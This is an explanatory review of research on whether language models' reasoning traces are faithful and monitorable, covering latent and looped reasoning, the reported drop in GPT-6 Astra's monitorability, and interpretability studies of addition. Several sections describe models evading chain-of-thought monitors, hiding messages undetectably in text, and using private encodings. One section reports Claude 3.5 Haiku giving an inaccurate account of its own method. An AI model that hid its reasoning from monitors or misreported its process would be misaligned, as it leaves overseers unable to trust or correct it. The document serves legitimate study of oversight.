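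They trained other models on shuffled traces, so that each maze came with the search from an unrelated maze, followed by the correct path for the original maze. They then trained all the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the solution. The table shows each model's results on the type of maze it was trained on. A trace counts as valid only if every line follows the rules of A* for the maze being solved and the search leads to the path the model gives.

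| Mazes and training traces | Solved | Valid traces among solved | Solved after reinforcement learning | Valid traces after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loops, correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 98.2% |
| No loops, shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Loops, correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Loops, shuffled traces | 89.1% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

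A model trained on the paths alone solved only 10% of the mazes without loops, so even irrelevant traces helped greatly. *Position* (2025), in which Kambhampati and several of the same researchers object to calling such text thinking, suggests that the traces may help by giving the training data a consistent pattern, whatever that pattern means. Consistent with this, when Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the traces, accuracy fell at first, then recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%.

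The models with shuffled traces can't have been relying on the searches in their traces, because those were searches of other mazes. They may have used the trace as extra tokens to compute in, as Pfau's model used its dots. The 10% baseline model outputs only a path, which gives it far fewer tokens to compute in, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a consistent pattern from the effect of extra tokens.

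The experiment also doesn't show how the models with correct traces worked. They are different networks, so they could use their written searches even if other networks learn to do without them. To find out, an experimenter would have to edit a correct search while the model was writing it and see whether the path changed.

Reinforcement learning cut the share of valid traces by almost half on mazes with loops, even as accuracy rose, but hardly changed it on mazes without loops. Rewarding only the solution can therefore let a trace depart from its official meaning, though it doesn't always. The validity check is strict, since one wrong line makes a whole trace invalid.

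### Traces that drift out of readable language

A language model's wording could also drift, as it did when DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. This may mean that the mixture was useful, but adding a second goal to training can lower performance on the first for other reasons.

The gibberish in some traces from R1 and QwQ looks like a more extreme case, though the hosting provider may have caused part of it. Such passages would be good evidence of a private notation if the model's answers depended on them. But they could also work as filler, or be noise that the model ignores, just as reasoning models usually recovered from a stray paragraph of Wikipedia.

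Editing the reasoning text could distinguish these possibilities. If replacing a strange passage with dots leaves the answers unchanged, the model did not need its content. If dots change the answers but a plain-English paraphrase does not, the passage had a meaning that people could recover. A private code would be the likely explanation only if both replacements changed the answers and the disruption of editing was not the cause. Without such tests, we know little about what the model uses gibberish for.

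### Why some problems need written steps

The argument from necessity starts from the same facts as *State over Tokens* but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. If one forward pass can't solve a problem, the model has to write something useful.

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the second. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 4 and 5, then 1 and 4, and finally 1 and 3 again. The ball's positions after each swap are 5, 5, 4, 1 and 3. A model that writes down these positions as it goes only has to combine the last position with the next swap at each step, however many swaps there are. A model that answers immediately has to process all the swaps within a fixed number of layers.

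The network could save layers by combining swaps in parallel. Any two neighbouring swaps combine into one rearrangement of the five cups, so the network could combine every such pair at once, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂ *n* rounds for *n* swaps, or 10 rounds for a thousand swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with *n*, though slowly, while the number of layers is fixed.

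*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the limit using complexity classes, which group problems by the resources needed to solve them. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve these problems using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than a power of the input length. Tracking swaps of five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. For four cups or fewer, a circuit of fixed depth is enough. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as is generally conjectured, no transformer can track the ball among five cups through sequences of every length in a single pass.

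Written steps remove this limit, and the number of steps matters:

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Solve only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best |
| About *n* | Simulate any finite-state machine, which includes tracking the cups |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

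To prove that written steps add this power, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with one token for each step of the machine. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified architecture. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes this as the typical strategy in such proofs, in which the written tokens record the machine's state and tape contents. Dots can't serve this purpose because, as Pfau and colleagues point out, a transformer stays within TC⁰ even if the number of dots grows as a power of the input length.

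These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, so we can't use them to determine when a particular network needs to write out steps. A network with 60 layers might combine thousands of swaps in one pass if it had learned the pairwise method in training. The 30-by-30 mazes also have a fixed size, so the theorems don't rule out a network that finds the path without a meaningful trace. A proof that some transformer can use written steps in this way doesn't show that training will produce one that does.

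Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, try to measure the limit for real networks. They count the longest chain of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one readable token and the next. For the smallest model they analysed in Google's Gemma 3 family, with a text of *T* tokens, the chain has at most

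*4,370 + 8 log₂ T*

operations, or 4,490 at the model's maximum length. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8. The largest Gemma 3 model has a limit of 11,662. These numbers greatly overstate how many steps of reasoning fit into a pass, because a single layer uses up many operations just adding up long lists of numbers.

The limit has not moved much. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and finds that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models. It also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. An architecture that fed its activations back into itself without writing words could raise the limit greatly.

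### Useful text and readable text

Korbak and colleagues base part of their case for monitoring on this limit. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues quote them, "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". If a harmful plan takes more dependent steps than a model can do in one pass, the model must write some of the intermediate results in the trace, where a monitor may find them.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this in 2025, in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. They chose tasks that a model could do well only with a reasoning trace, and checked whether it could still do them while hiding what it was doing from a monitor. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, models struggled to do both. Levy and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that models can avoid mentioning relevant topics. The two descriptions are compatible because,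 according to Brauer and colleagues, models needed significant help to evade the monitor.

The necessity argument guarantees that a trace contains useful information, but not that people can read it. Suppose the model tracking the cups wrote position 1 as 3, 2 as 5, 3 as 1, 4 as 2 and 5 as 4. It would write "4, 4, 2, 3, 1" and translate the last number back before answering. Every position in the trace would be wrong if read literally, but the model would do just as well as it would with the ordinary numbers. The argument therefore supports dependence on hard tasks, but it doesn't establish correspondence.

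Reasoning text is readable because of how models are trained. Korbak and colleagues expect pretraining to keep words close to their ordinary meanings. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree, but warn that this could change if developers scale up reasoning training, which has so far shaped traces less than pretraining has. Even Levy and colleagues consider it possible that models are biased toward ordinary meanings, which would make elaborate codes less likely than their Catalan example suggests. However, theoretical work shows that transformers can hide messages in text undetectably, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that fine-tuning could eventually train a model to do so.

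Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude this problem from their measure. They count a token as readable if the network first learned to produce it by imitating human text or other media that people understand, and developers have not since added new kinds of output or changed what the tokens encode. Tokens still count as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning, even if it makes the trace illegible in practice. They chose this rule so that developers could calculate the depth before training a model, and they recommend measuring monitorability separately.

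Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a readable snapshot of the model's state falls far short of explaining its algorithm, although models that imitate human reasoning often write out their method too. The positions "5, 5, 4, 1, 3" are all correct, but they don't prove that the model applied the swaps one at a time, as a reader would naturally assume. With only five swaps, it could also have combined them in pairs to find the answer in one pass, then filled in the positions because its training data usually showed them.

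## Reasoning that is never written down

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a network carries out in its activations and never writes as words. Every transformer can do some of it. DeepSeek V3, for example, recalled two atomic numbers and added them without writing either one, with only a row of dots before its answer. But an ordinary transformer runs through its layers only once before choosing each token, and only that token passes from the last layer back to the first. Researchers have loosened this limit mainly by feeding activations back into the network in place of words, or by running the same layers several times before each word.

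### Feeding activations back in place of words

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies Coconut and CODI, two methods that replace the words in a model's reasoning with activations. In one test problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 minutes to solve a sudoku, and the model must calculate how long she spent solving 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus.

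A model that reasons in words might write 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70. It writes the 30 by turning the last layer's list of numbers into probabilities and picking the token "30". The next pass starts from the list of numbers that stands for that token. After a marker that opens the latent reasoning, a Coconut model skips the token and uses the last layer's list directly as the input at the next position. It repeats this a fixed number of times, six in these experiments, and then a closing marker returns it to ordinary text. CODI works the same way, except that a small extra network transforms the list before it goes back in.

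Each latent step runs through all the model's layers again and can build on the step before, but it produces no text for a person to read. The list of numbers passed between steps can also hold more information than a word can. Some theorists have argued that a model could use it to follow several paths through a problem at once.

Coconut and CODI both learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes its steps, then replaces those steps with latent ones in stages until no written steps remain. CODI trains a model that writes its steps together with one that uses latent steps, and pushes their activations to match at one key token.

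### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, still writes words. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, explains the idea with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model from July 2026. At each position, the token's list of numbers passes through all 22 of the model's layers, and the result passes through the same layers again before the model chooses the next token. The two passes amount to 44 layers' worth of computation, but the model stores the weights of only 22.

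Looping saves memory, but a pass still takes about as much computation as it would with 44 separate layers. Looping also seems to help with some tasks more than others. Raschka describes a 3.5-billion-weight model with two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing ones. The user can choose the number of loops, and at 32 loops a token goes through 132 layers' worth of computation. The model's scores on HellaSwag, the text-completion test, stopped improving much after about eight loops, while its scores on mathematics and programming improved with more loops. In separate experiments that Raschka cites, looping hardly changed how many facts a model could store but improved its multi-step mathematics.

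In a looped model, the number of layers times the number of loops limits the length of the chain of hidden steps between two words. In Coconut, the chain grows with every latent step. The looped model's limit depends on how it stores activations. Nanbeige stores them separately for each of its two passes. If the first pass at a new token could read what the last pass had stored at earlier tokens, results could travel from late layers back to early ones without going through a word. According to Raschka, Nanbeige's developers tried sharing stored activations between passes to save memory, but the model performed worse.

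### What the latent steps contained

The models that Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained are tiny by current standards. They started from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and a Llama model with about a billion. The tasks are small too. One is school arithmetic with at most eight steps. The other two, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, are puzzles about whether something belongs to a category, given a set of statements like "every cat is a mammal", and they take three to six steps. These are the accuracies for the models based on GPT-2 Small:

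| How the model answers | Arithmetic | ProsQA puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 16.8% | 76.0% |
| After writing its steps | 41.6% | 74.2% |
| After latent steps (Coconut) | 33.1% | 98.0% |
| After latent steps (CODI) | 42.2% | 81.6% |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested whether Coconut's 98% is evidence of latent reasoning. They inserted the closing marker early, after zero to five latent steps, and checked whether the answer matched the one the model gave after six. On both kinds of puzzle, the latent models rarely needed any of their steps to reach that answer, while the models that wrote their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of theirs.

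Coconut's high score probably came from its training on worked solutions, which the model that answers immediately never saw. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore used the same data to train more models that could answer in all three ways. On the puzzles, Coconut then did equally well with and without latent steps, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. This is evidence that Coconut does not solve such puzzles by searching many paths in its latent steps, although it might do some searching while it reads the question.

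On arithmetic, the original latent models needed some of their latent steps, but the models trained to answer in all three ways (immediately, with latent steps or with written steps) again gained little from the latent steps. In three of these four models, answering immediately scored within 2.4 points of latent reasoning, and in the fourth, latent reasoning was 5.9 points ahead. Writing the steps out beat latent reasoning by 3.5 to 29.3 points. A network trained only with latent steps may come to rely on them for problems that a similar network can solve without them.

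Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the latent steps by applying the network's output layer to each one and listing the ten highest-ranked tokens, much as Brauer and colleagues did with dots. For Carmen's problem, the top-ranked tokens included 30, 40 and 70, in that order. A search program then worked backwards from each answer to check whether every number in a correct solution appeared before the result it helped produce.

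When the model's answer was right, the program found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. The program was allowed to take starting numbers from the question, which seems fair because the network can read them there too. Without that allowance, the rate fell from 93% to 65% for the best model and to between 8% and 17% for the other three, so most of the models encoded mainly their intermediate results. Solutions borrowed from other problems turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, even when the program counted the best of five, so the method doesn't find a solution in just any set of numbers. When the model's answer was wrong, a correct solution still appeared 24% to 36% of the time.

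A second method needs no solution in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe guessed which calculation a latent step encodes, changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. For example, if the question is changed so that Carmen solves 6 crosswords, the decoded 30 should become 60. With the best model, they could confirm a whole chain of steps for 67% of correct answers when all three checks had to succeed on every step, and for 93% when only one had to. The Coconut model built on Llama scored up to 49 percentage points lower.

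These checks show that the decoded numbers change with the question, but not that the network uses them, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge. Activation patching could test whether it does. The steps may also be readable because both methods train a model to compress solutions that people wrote. If a model learned latent reasoning during pretraining instead, its steps would be less likely to map onto words.

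### GPT-6 Astra

On September 1, 2026, The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. "Neuralese" is researchers' name for reasoning in a form that people can't reliably understand.

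OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and long traces but does not mention looping. Some of the company's researchers came close to confirming the report when they said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible (Kahn, *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, 2026). Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra loops, but calls this a rumour.

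The change in Astra's traces is better documented. When OpenAI released the model on September 3, it disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in the system card. Raschka notes that the card mostly associates the decrease with shorter, less informative traces, so it doesn't mean that Astra writes gibberish.

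Safety researchers reacted to the report before OpenAI had released these results. Ryan Greenblatt thought the change, if OpenAI had really made it, might be the worst setback yet for AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts in Kahn's article were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the technique and loop much further.

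Some of the criticism was about consistency, because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the paper also asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. OpenAI did report the decrease, but it has not published the architectural details that would let outsiders look for the cause.

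### How much a limit on depth guarantees

Within hours of the report, Pachocki replied that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 needed written steps for hard problems, so Hashim reasons that a model at most twice as deep should need them too. Pachocki also said that monitoring was becoming harder, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

The statement fits both a looped network and an ordinary one with up to twice as many layers. The LessWrong post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra has three or four loops, and argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once.

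A factor of two may still matter a good deal. In the example of the swapped cups, a network that combined swaps in pairs could square the number of swaps it handled by doubling its rounds, if it had learned the method and had room for all the swaps. The post cites a rough estimate from real models that a model with 1.3 times as many layers can solve problems twice as long without a trace, where length is the time people take to solve them. On that estimate, twice as many layers would allow problems about six times as long. Loops probably add less than new layers do, and the estimate is shaky. But it fits a warning from the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, whom the post quotes, that limits on depth guarantee little unless they are very low.

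Greenblatt raised a different objection, that Astra might use few loops now and many more later, after little or no extra training. The number of loops in the 3.5-billion-weight model is adjustable, and its developers ran it with up to 64. Results from other looped models suggest that adding many loops may not be worthwhile. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable. The largest looped model in the post, with 20 billion weights, uses two loops, although that figure comes from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the same holds at Astra's scale.

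### Whether looping explains the shorter traces

Raschka argues that reusing layers need not make a model less interpretable, because it does not suppress the written trace. It adds computation before each token, as any extra layer would, and a larger ordinary model can also get by with less writing. At the same accuracy, Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, and Raschka doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable than Luna for that reason. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so it has less backtracking to write down.

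This is a good argument against inferring the architecture from the length of the traces, but it is less convincing as reassurance. OpenAI found in 2025 that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that a smaller model with more reasoning could match a larger one while being easier to monitor. So Sol may well be harder to monitor than Luna.

Differences in output length also don't seem to explain the whole decrease in monitorability. According to The Stack, the system card reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, so less of the reasoning appears to be visible in Astra's traces even when they are as long as Sol's. Looping could cause this by moving some steps into the activations, but better training could too. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, attributed the decrease to the models' greater intelligence and not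 to "architecture changes".

Some experimental evidence suggests that architecture can shorten traces. Raschka describes a 1-billion-weight model whose developers combined each written token with the last layer's activations from the previous position. Its traces on mathematics problems became shorter without losing accuracy. The effect disappeared after the developers trained the model to follow instructions, and they did not test whether extra layers would have done the same. OpenAI has not published a comparison between Astra and an unlooped model of similar ability, which would be needed to establish whether looping shortens Astra's traces.

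### Capability without a trace

Pachocki's reasons became clearer in November, when he and colleagues published OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). One of their main measures was how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. They found that this ability improves as the perplexity of the base model, the network at the end of pretraining, goes down.

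Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

*perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each actual next token)*

A model that gives every actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Raising those probabilities to 1/6 lowers the perplexity to 6. Pretraining directly aims to reduce perplexity, so almost any improvement in pretraining lowers it. One plausible reason perplexity is linked to unwritten reasoning is that human text often leaves out steps. To predict the result of a calculation that the writer didn't show, a model has to do some of that calculation in its activations.

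draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together. The relationship is a correlation between models that can also differ in size, data and design, so it doesn't isolate perplexity as the cause. And a model that can solve a problem without a trace may still write one. OpenAI accordingly calls this ability an imperfect proxy for monitorability, but it does expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Other testers see a similar trend. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

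The November results don't rule out architecture as a cause, because OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a trace. Architecture and perplexity are also partly linked, since looping is one way to lower perplexity. In one study that Raschka cites, looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation than ordinary ones to predict text equally well. But even if every developer kept to GPT-4's depth, better pretraining would probably let models do more of their reasoning between one written word and the next.

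## What it means for a network to implement an algorithm, tested on addition

The more a model computes between written words, the more it matters whether researchers can identify the procedure in its activations. To do this, they need a testable definition of what it means for a network to run a particular algorithm. The most developed definition is causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Addition is a good test case because the school method is familiar and we always know what its intermediate values should be.

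To add 36 and 59, the school method adds the units, 6 + 9 = 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1. It then adds the tens and the carry, 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95. The carry is a variable that can be 0 or 1. If we change it to 0 before adding the tens, the units digit is still 5, but the tens digit becomes 8, so the answer is 85.

Under causal abstraction, a network implements this algorithm if there is a map from its activations to the algorithm's variables, and changing the activations has the same effect as changing the variables they map to. If τ is the map, then for every change that it can translate,

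*τ(network's state after the change) = algorithm's state after the matching change*

Matching answers alone would not satisfy this, as the two ways of finding a greatest common divisor showed.

### Swapping the carry

Researchers don't know in advance which activations would represent a carry of 0, so they take them from another problem, for example by activation patching. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Suppose a network is adding 36 and 59, and we replace the activations that we think represent the carry with those from 12 + 24, which has no carry. The new answer suggests what the activations represented.

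| Answer after the swap | What the swapped activations probably represented |
|---|---|
| 85 | The carry alone |
| 86 | The whole result of the units column, both digit and carry |
| 36 | The final answer to the other problem |
| 95 | Nothing that the network went on to use |

Repeating this for many pairs of problems gives a score called interchange intervention accuracy:

*accuracy = swaps where the network gives the algorithm's answer / all swaps*

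A score of 100% means that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network, at least for the swaps tested, and a lower score means that it is an approximate one. The score also depends on which pairs are chosen. If both problems have a carry, the swap should leave the answer at 95, so a swap that does nothing counts as a success. If the carries matched in half the pairs, a swap that does nothing would score 50%. Using only pairs with opposite carries avoids this problem.

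Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so it may be impossible to swap the carry by replacing a few of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, distributed alignment search. This method learns an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of the new coordinates and converts the result back. Training adjusts the map, but not the network's weights, so that the swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible. The researcher then scores the map on pairs that weren't used in training. The map is usually a rotation, a kind of linear map.

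*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the network and the algorithm can agree under every matching change without this showing where the network represents each variable, such as the carry. A stricter definition, constructive causal abstraction, gives each variable its own part of the network, with no overlap.

### A probe can find a carry that the network never computes

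The units column produces a carry exactly when its two digits add up to 10 or more. A linear probe, the usual kind, checks whether a weighted sum of the activations passes a threshold. If the activations encode the sizes of the two digits separately, the probe can compute the carry itself by adding them. It could therefore predict the carry perfectly even if the network doesn't use one.

A probe can also miss a carry that the network uses, for example if the network spreads it over several tokens or encodes it in a way that no weighted sum can recover. Whether a probe can read the carry is therefore a separate question from whether the model uses it.

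### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more readable component trained to imitate them. The component's units, called features, often respond to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. An attribution graph then shows which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

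For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

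This description has no carry, because the tens digit comes from the estimate. Haiku's mistakes might not reveal the lack of a carry. If the estimate had been 89, the closest number ending in 5 would have been 85, the same answer someone gets by forgetting to carry the 1.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit path by replacing one feature with another. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Haiku had to supply the year. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, so the sum was 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998, which has the right last digit for 9 + 9. This is good evidence that Haiku uses the table, but it doesn't test the estimate of size.

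Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate result. It correctly evaluated (4 + 5) * 3 as 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed toward writing "9" and, because a multiplication remained, also activated features that used the 9 to reach 27.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The readable component also imitates the model imperfectly, so a graph is a hypothesis until an intervention on the model itself supports it.

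They then told Haiku to answer the sum in one word, and it wrote 95. When they asked how it got that, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for the 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before, with no sign of the school method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process.

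Haiku wrote this incorrect explanation after answering without a reasoning trace, so the explanation could not have helped to produce the answer. If Haiku had written "carry the 1" before answering, later forward passes could have used those words. The result is therefore evidence against asking models to explain their answers afterwards, but much weaker evidence about text that a model writes before answering.

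### The "bag of heuristics"

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give a different description in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied four language models, mainly the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers to the last position. The second step in each layer, which works on each position separately, then builds up the answer there. From layer 16 of 32 onward, a probe could find the answer at that position.

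About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the probability of every number in that range. Others, for instance, respond when the first number is even. Each rule raises the probability of many wrong answers as well as the right one, but for 226 − 68 the small increases add up to make 158 the most probable answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules contribute independently and in no particular order.

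Of the most important neurons, 91% matched at least one type of rule, meaning that the neuron's strongest responses overlapped enough with the cases the rule covers. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that rule should apply, and by less on other problems. Disabling neurons from several of the rules relevant to a problem reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number from irrelevant ones. When the model got a problem wrong, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but together they contributed slightly less to the right answer than on problems it got right.

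The two descriptions overlap a good deal. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 resembles Haiku's feature for sums near 92. They differ in how the pieces fit together. Haiku's graph has a sequence of steps, while in the bag of heuristics each neuron contributes separately to the answer. A neuron can respond to the size of a result only if it receives or computes an estimate of that size, so the bag of heuristics leaves part of the calculation unexplained.

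Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither robust algorithms nor memorisation. They use "robust algorithm" to mean a general method, like the one children learn, that works on numbers of any size. If an algorithm is any finite procedure with named intermediate states, then adding up votes is also an algorithm, though a poor one. The models in their study also had little chance to use the school method. Llama 3 encodes any number up to 1,000 as one token, so its input doesn't contain the separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

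### Written addition in Olmo 3

Those experiments tested addition without written steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for the carry in both a model's activations and its text. The model was the 7-billion-weight Instruct version of Olmo 3, whose developers released copies, called checkpoints, from successive stages of training. Dalton compared the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and the final reinforcement learning. The traces studied were the short step-by-step solutions that the Instruct version writes on request, because the version of Olmo 3 trained to write long reasoning traces wrote too much on longer sums. Longer traces may work differently.

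The problems were sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. Many of the two-digit sums appeared in the public post-training data, but only one of the four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones did. Each checkpoint answered every problem twice, once directly and once after writing out its steps.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps | Change in points | Statistically significant? |
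|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 79.1% | 84.1% | +5.0 | No |
| After preference training | 83.3% | 80.8% | −2.6 | No |
| Final | 86.9% | 93.1% | +6.2 | Yes |

Only the final checkpoint gained significantly from writing its steps, but this doesn't establish that it gained more than the others. On the 290 problems that allowed a direct comparison, it gained 3.8 points more than the first checkpoint, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.255). The figures also exclude problems the model failed to finish, including about half of the final checkpoint's six-digit sums.

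Dalton then trained linear probes on the first and final checkpoints, but not the middle one. At the end of the prompt, the probes predicted the carry coming into a column with 71% accuracy for the first checkpoint and 74% for the final one. Always guessing the more common value would have scored 57%. Two-thirds of the way through the trace, the probes scored only 57% and 61%. So in both checkpoints, the carry was moderately readable at the end of the prompt but hardly readable partway through the trace.

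To test whether the models used this information, Dalton first steered them along the probe's direction. This was no better than steering along random directions at moving them toward the answer with the opposite carry. Dalton then used a form of distributed alignment search that learns how large a part of the activations to swap. Dalton trained it on 1,024 pairs of four-digit problems with opposite carries into one column, chosen so that reversing the carry should change a single digit of the answer. In 2347 + 1128 = 3475, for example, the units carry a 1 into the tens, and removing it should give 3465.

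On 64 new pairs, the swap produced the complete predicted answer once (1.6%) in the first checkpoint and eight times (12.5%) in the final one. The swapped part took up about half of the layer's dimensions, so the swap did not locate the carry precisely. In the first checkpoint, it left the other digits intact only 62.5% of the time.

Activation patching did worse. Dalton replaced the activations at layer 27 for the eight tokens before the relevant column, and across 64 pairs this never produced the complete predicted answer. In a small exploratory test on traces the models had written naturally, patching shifted the probabilities slightly toward the predicted digit, but the effect on the whole answer was smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero.

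These failures count against the idea that the model keeps the carry in one easily isolated place, but they don't rule out a carry altogether. The network might spread it over more tokens or layers, or encode it in a way that a rotation can't isolate. Also, if the model has already written "carry 1", later layers can attend to those words again, so changing the activations at one layer may not override them.

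### Which written steps the addition depended on

In another experiment, Dalton gave each checkpoint the traces that the others had written. All three did about equally well with traces from the same source, and all were most accurate with traces from the final checkpoint. Training therefore seems to have improved the traces more than the model's ability to use them.

A smaller test with 100 easier two- and four-digit sums gives reason for caution, because even the final checkpoint's traces did not help. Without any trace, the first checkpoint scored 99% and the final checkpoint 98%. They scored 89% and 91% when they continued from the first checkpoint's traces, and 96% and 95% when they continued from the final checkpoint's. It was again not statistically clear whether the two checkpoints benefited by different amounts from the better traces.

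The traces could cause errors. On ten of the sums, both checkpoints could answer correctly without a trace, but the first checkpoint had written one ending in a wrong answer. Given these traces, the first checkpoint repeated the wrong answer all ten times and the final one seven times. The answers clearly depended on the text, but Dalton leaves open whether the models calculated from the trace, checked their work against it or only copied the answer at its end.

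When interrupted before writing any steps, the checkpoints could often give the right answer. Their accuracy fell sharply after the first few steps, stayed low through much of the trace and recovered near the end. Halfway through, fewer than a fifth of the runs had reached a correct answer that they then kept. An unfinished column calculation may push a model toward writing an intermediate number, so the fall doesn't mean that the model had lost the information it needed.

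Dalton tested whether the written carries mattered by applying the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors* to short pieces of the traces. Pieces that applied a carry affected later predictions more in the preference-trained and final checkpoints than in the first one. The preference-trained checkpoint was as sensitive to these pieces as the final one but less accurate, so a model can be sensitive to a written carry without using it well. The differences between checkpoints were smaller for borrowing in subtraction.

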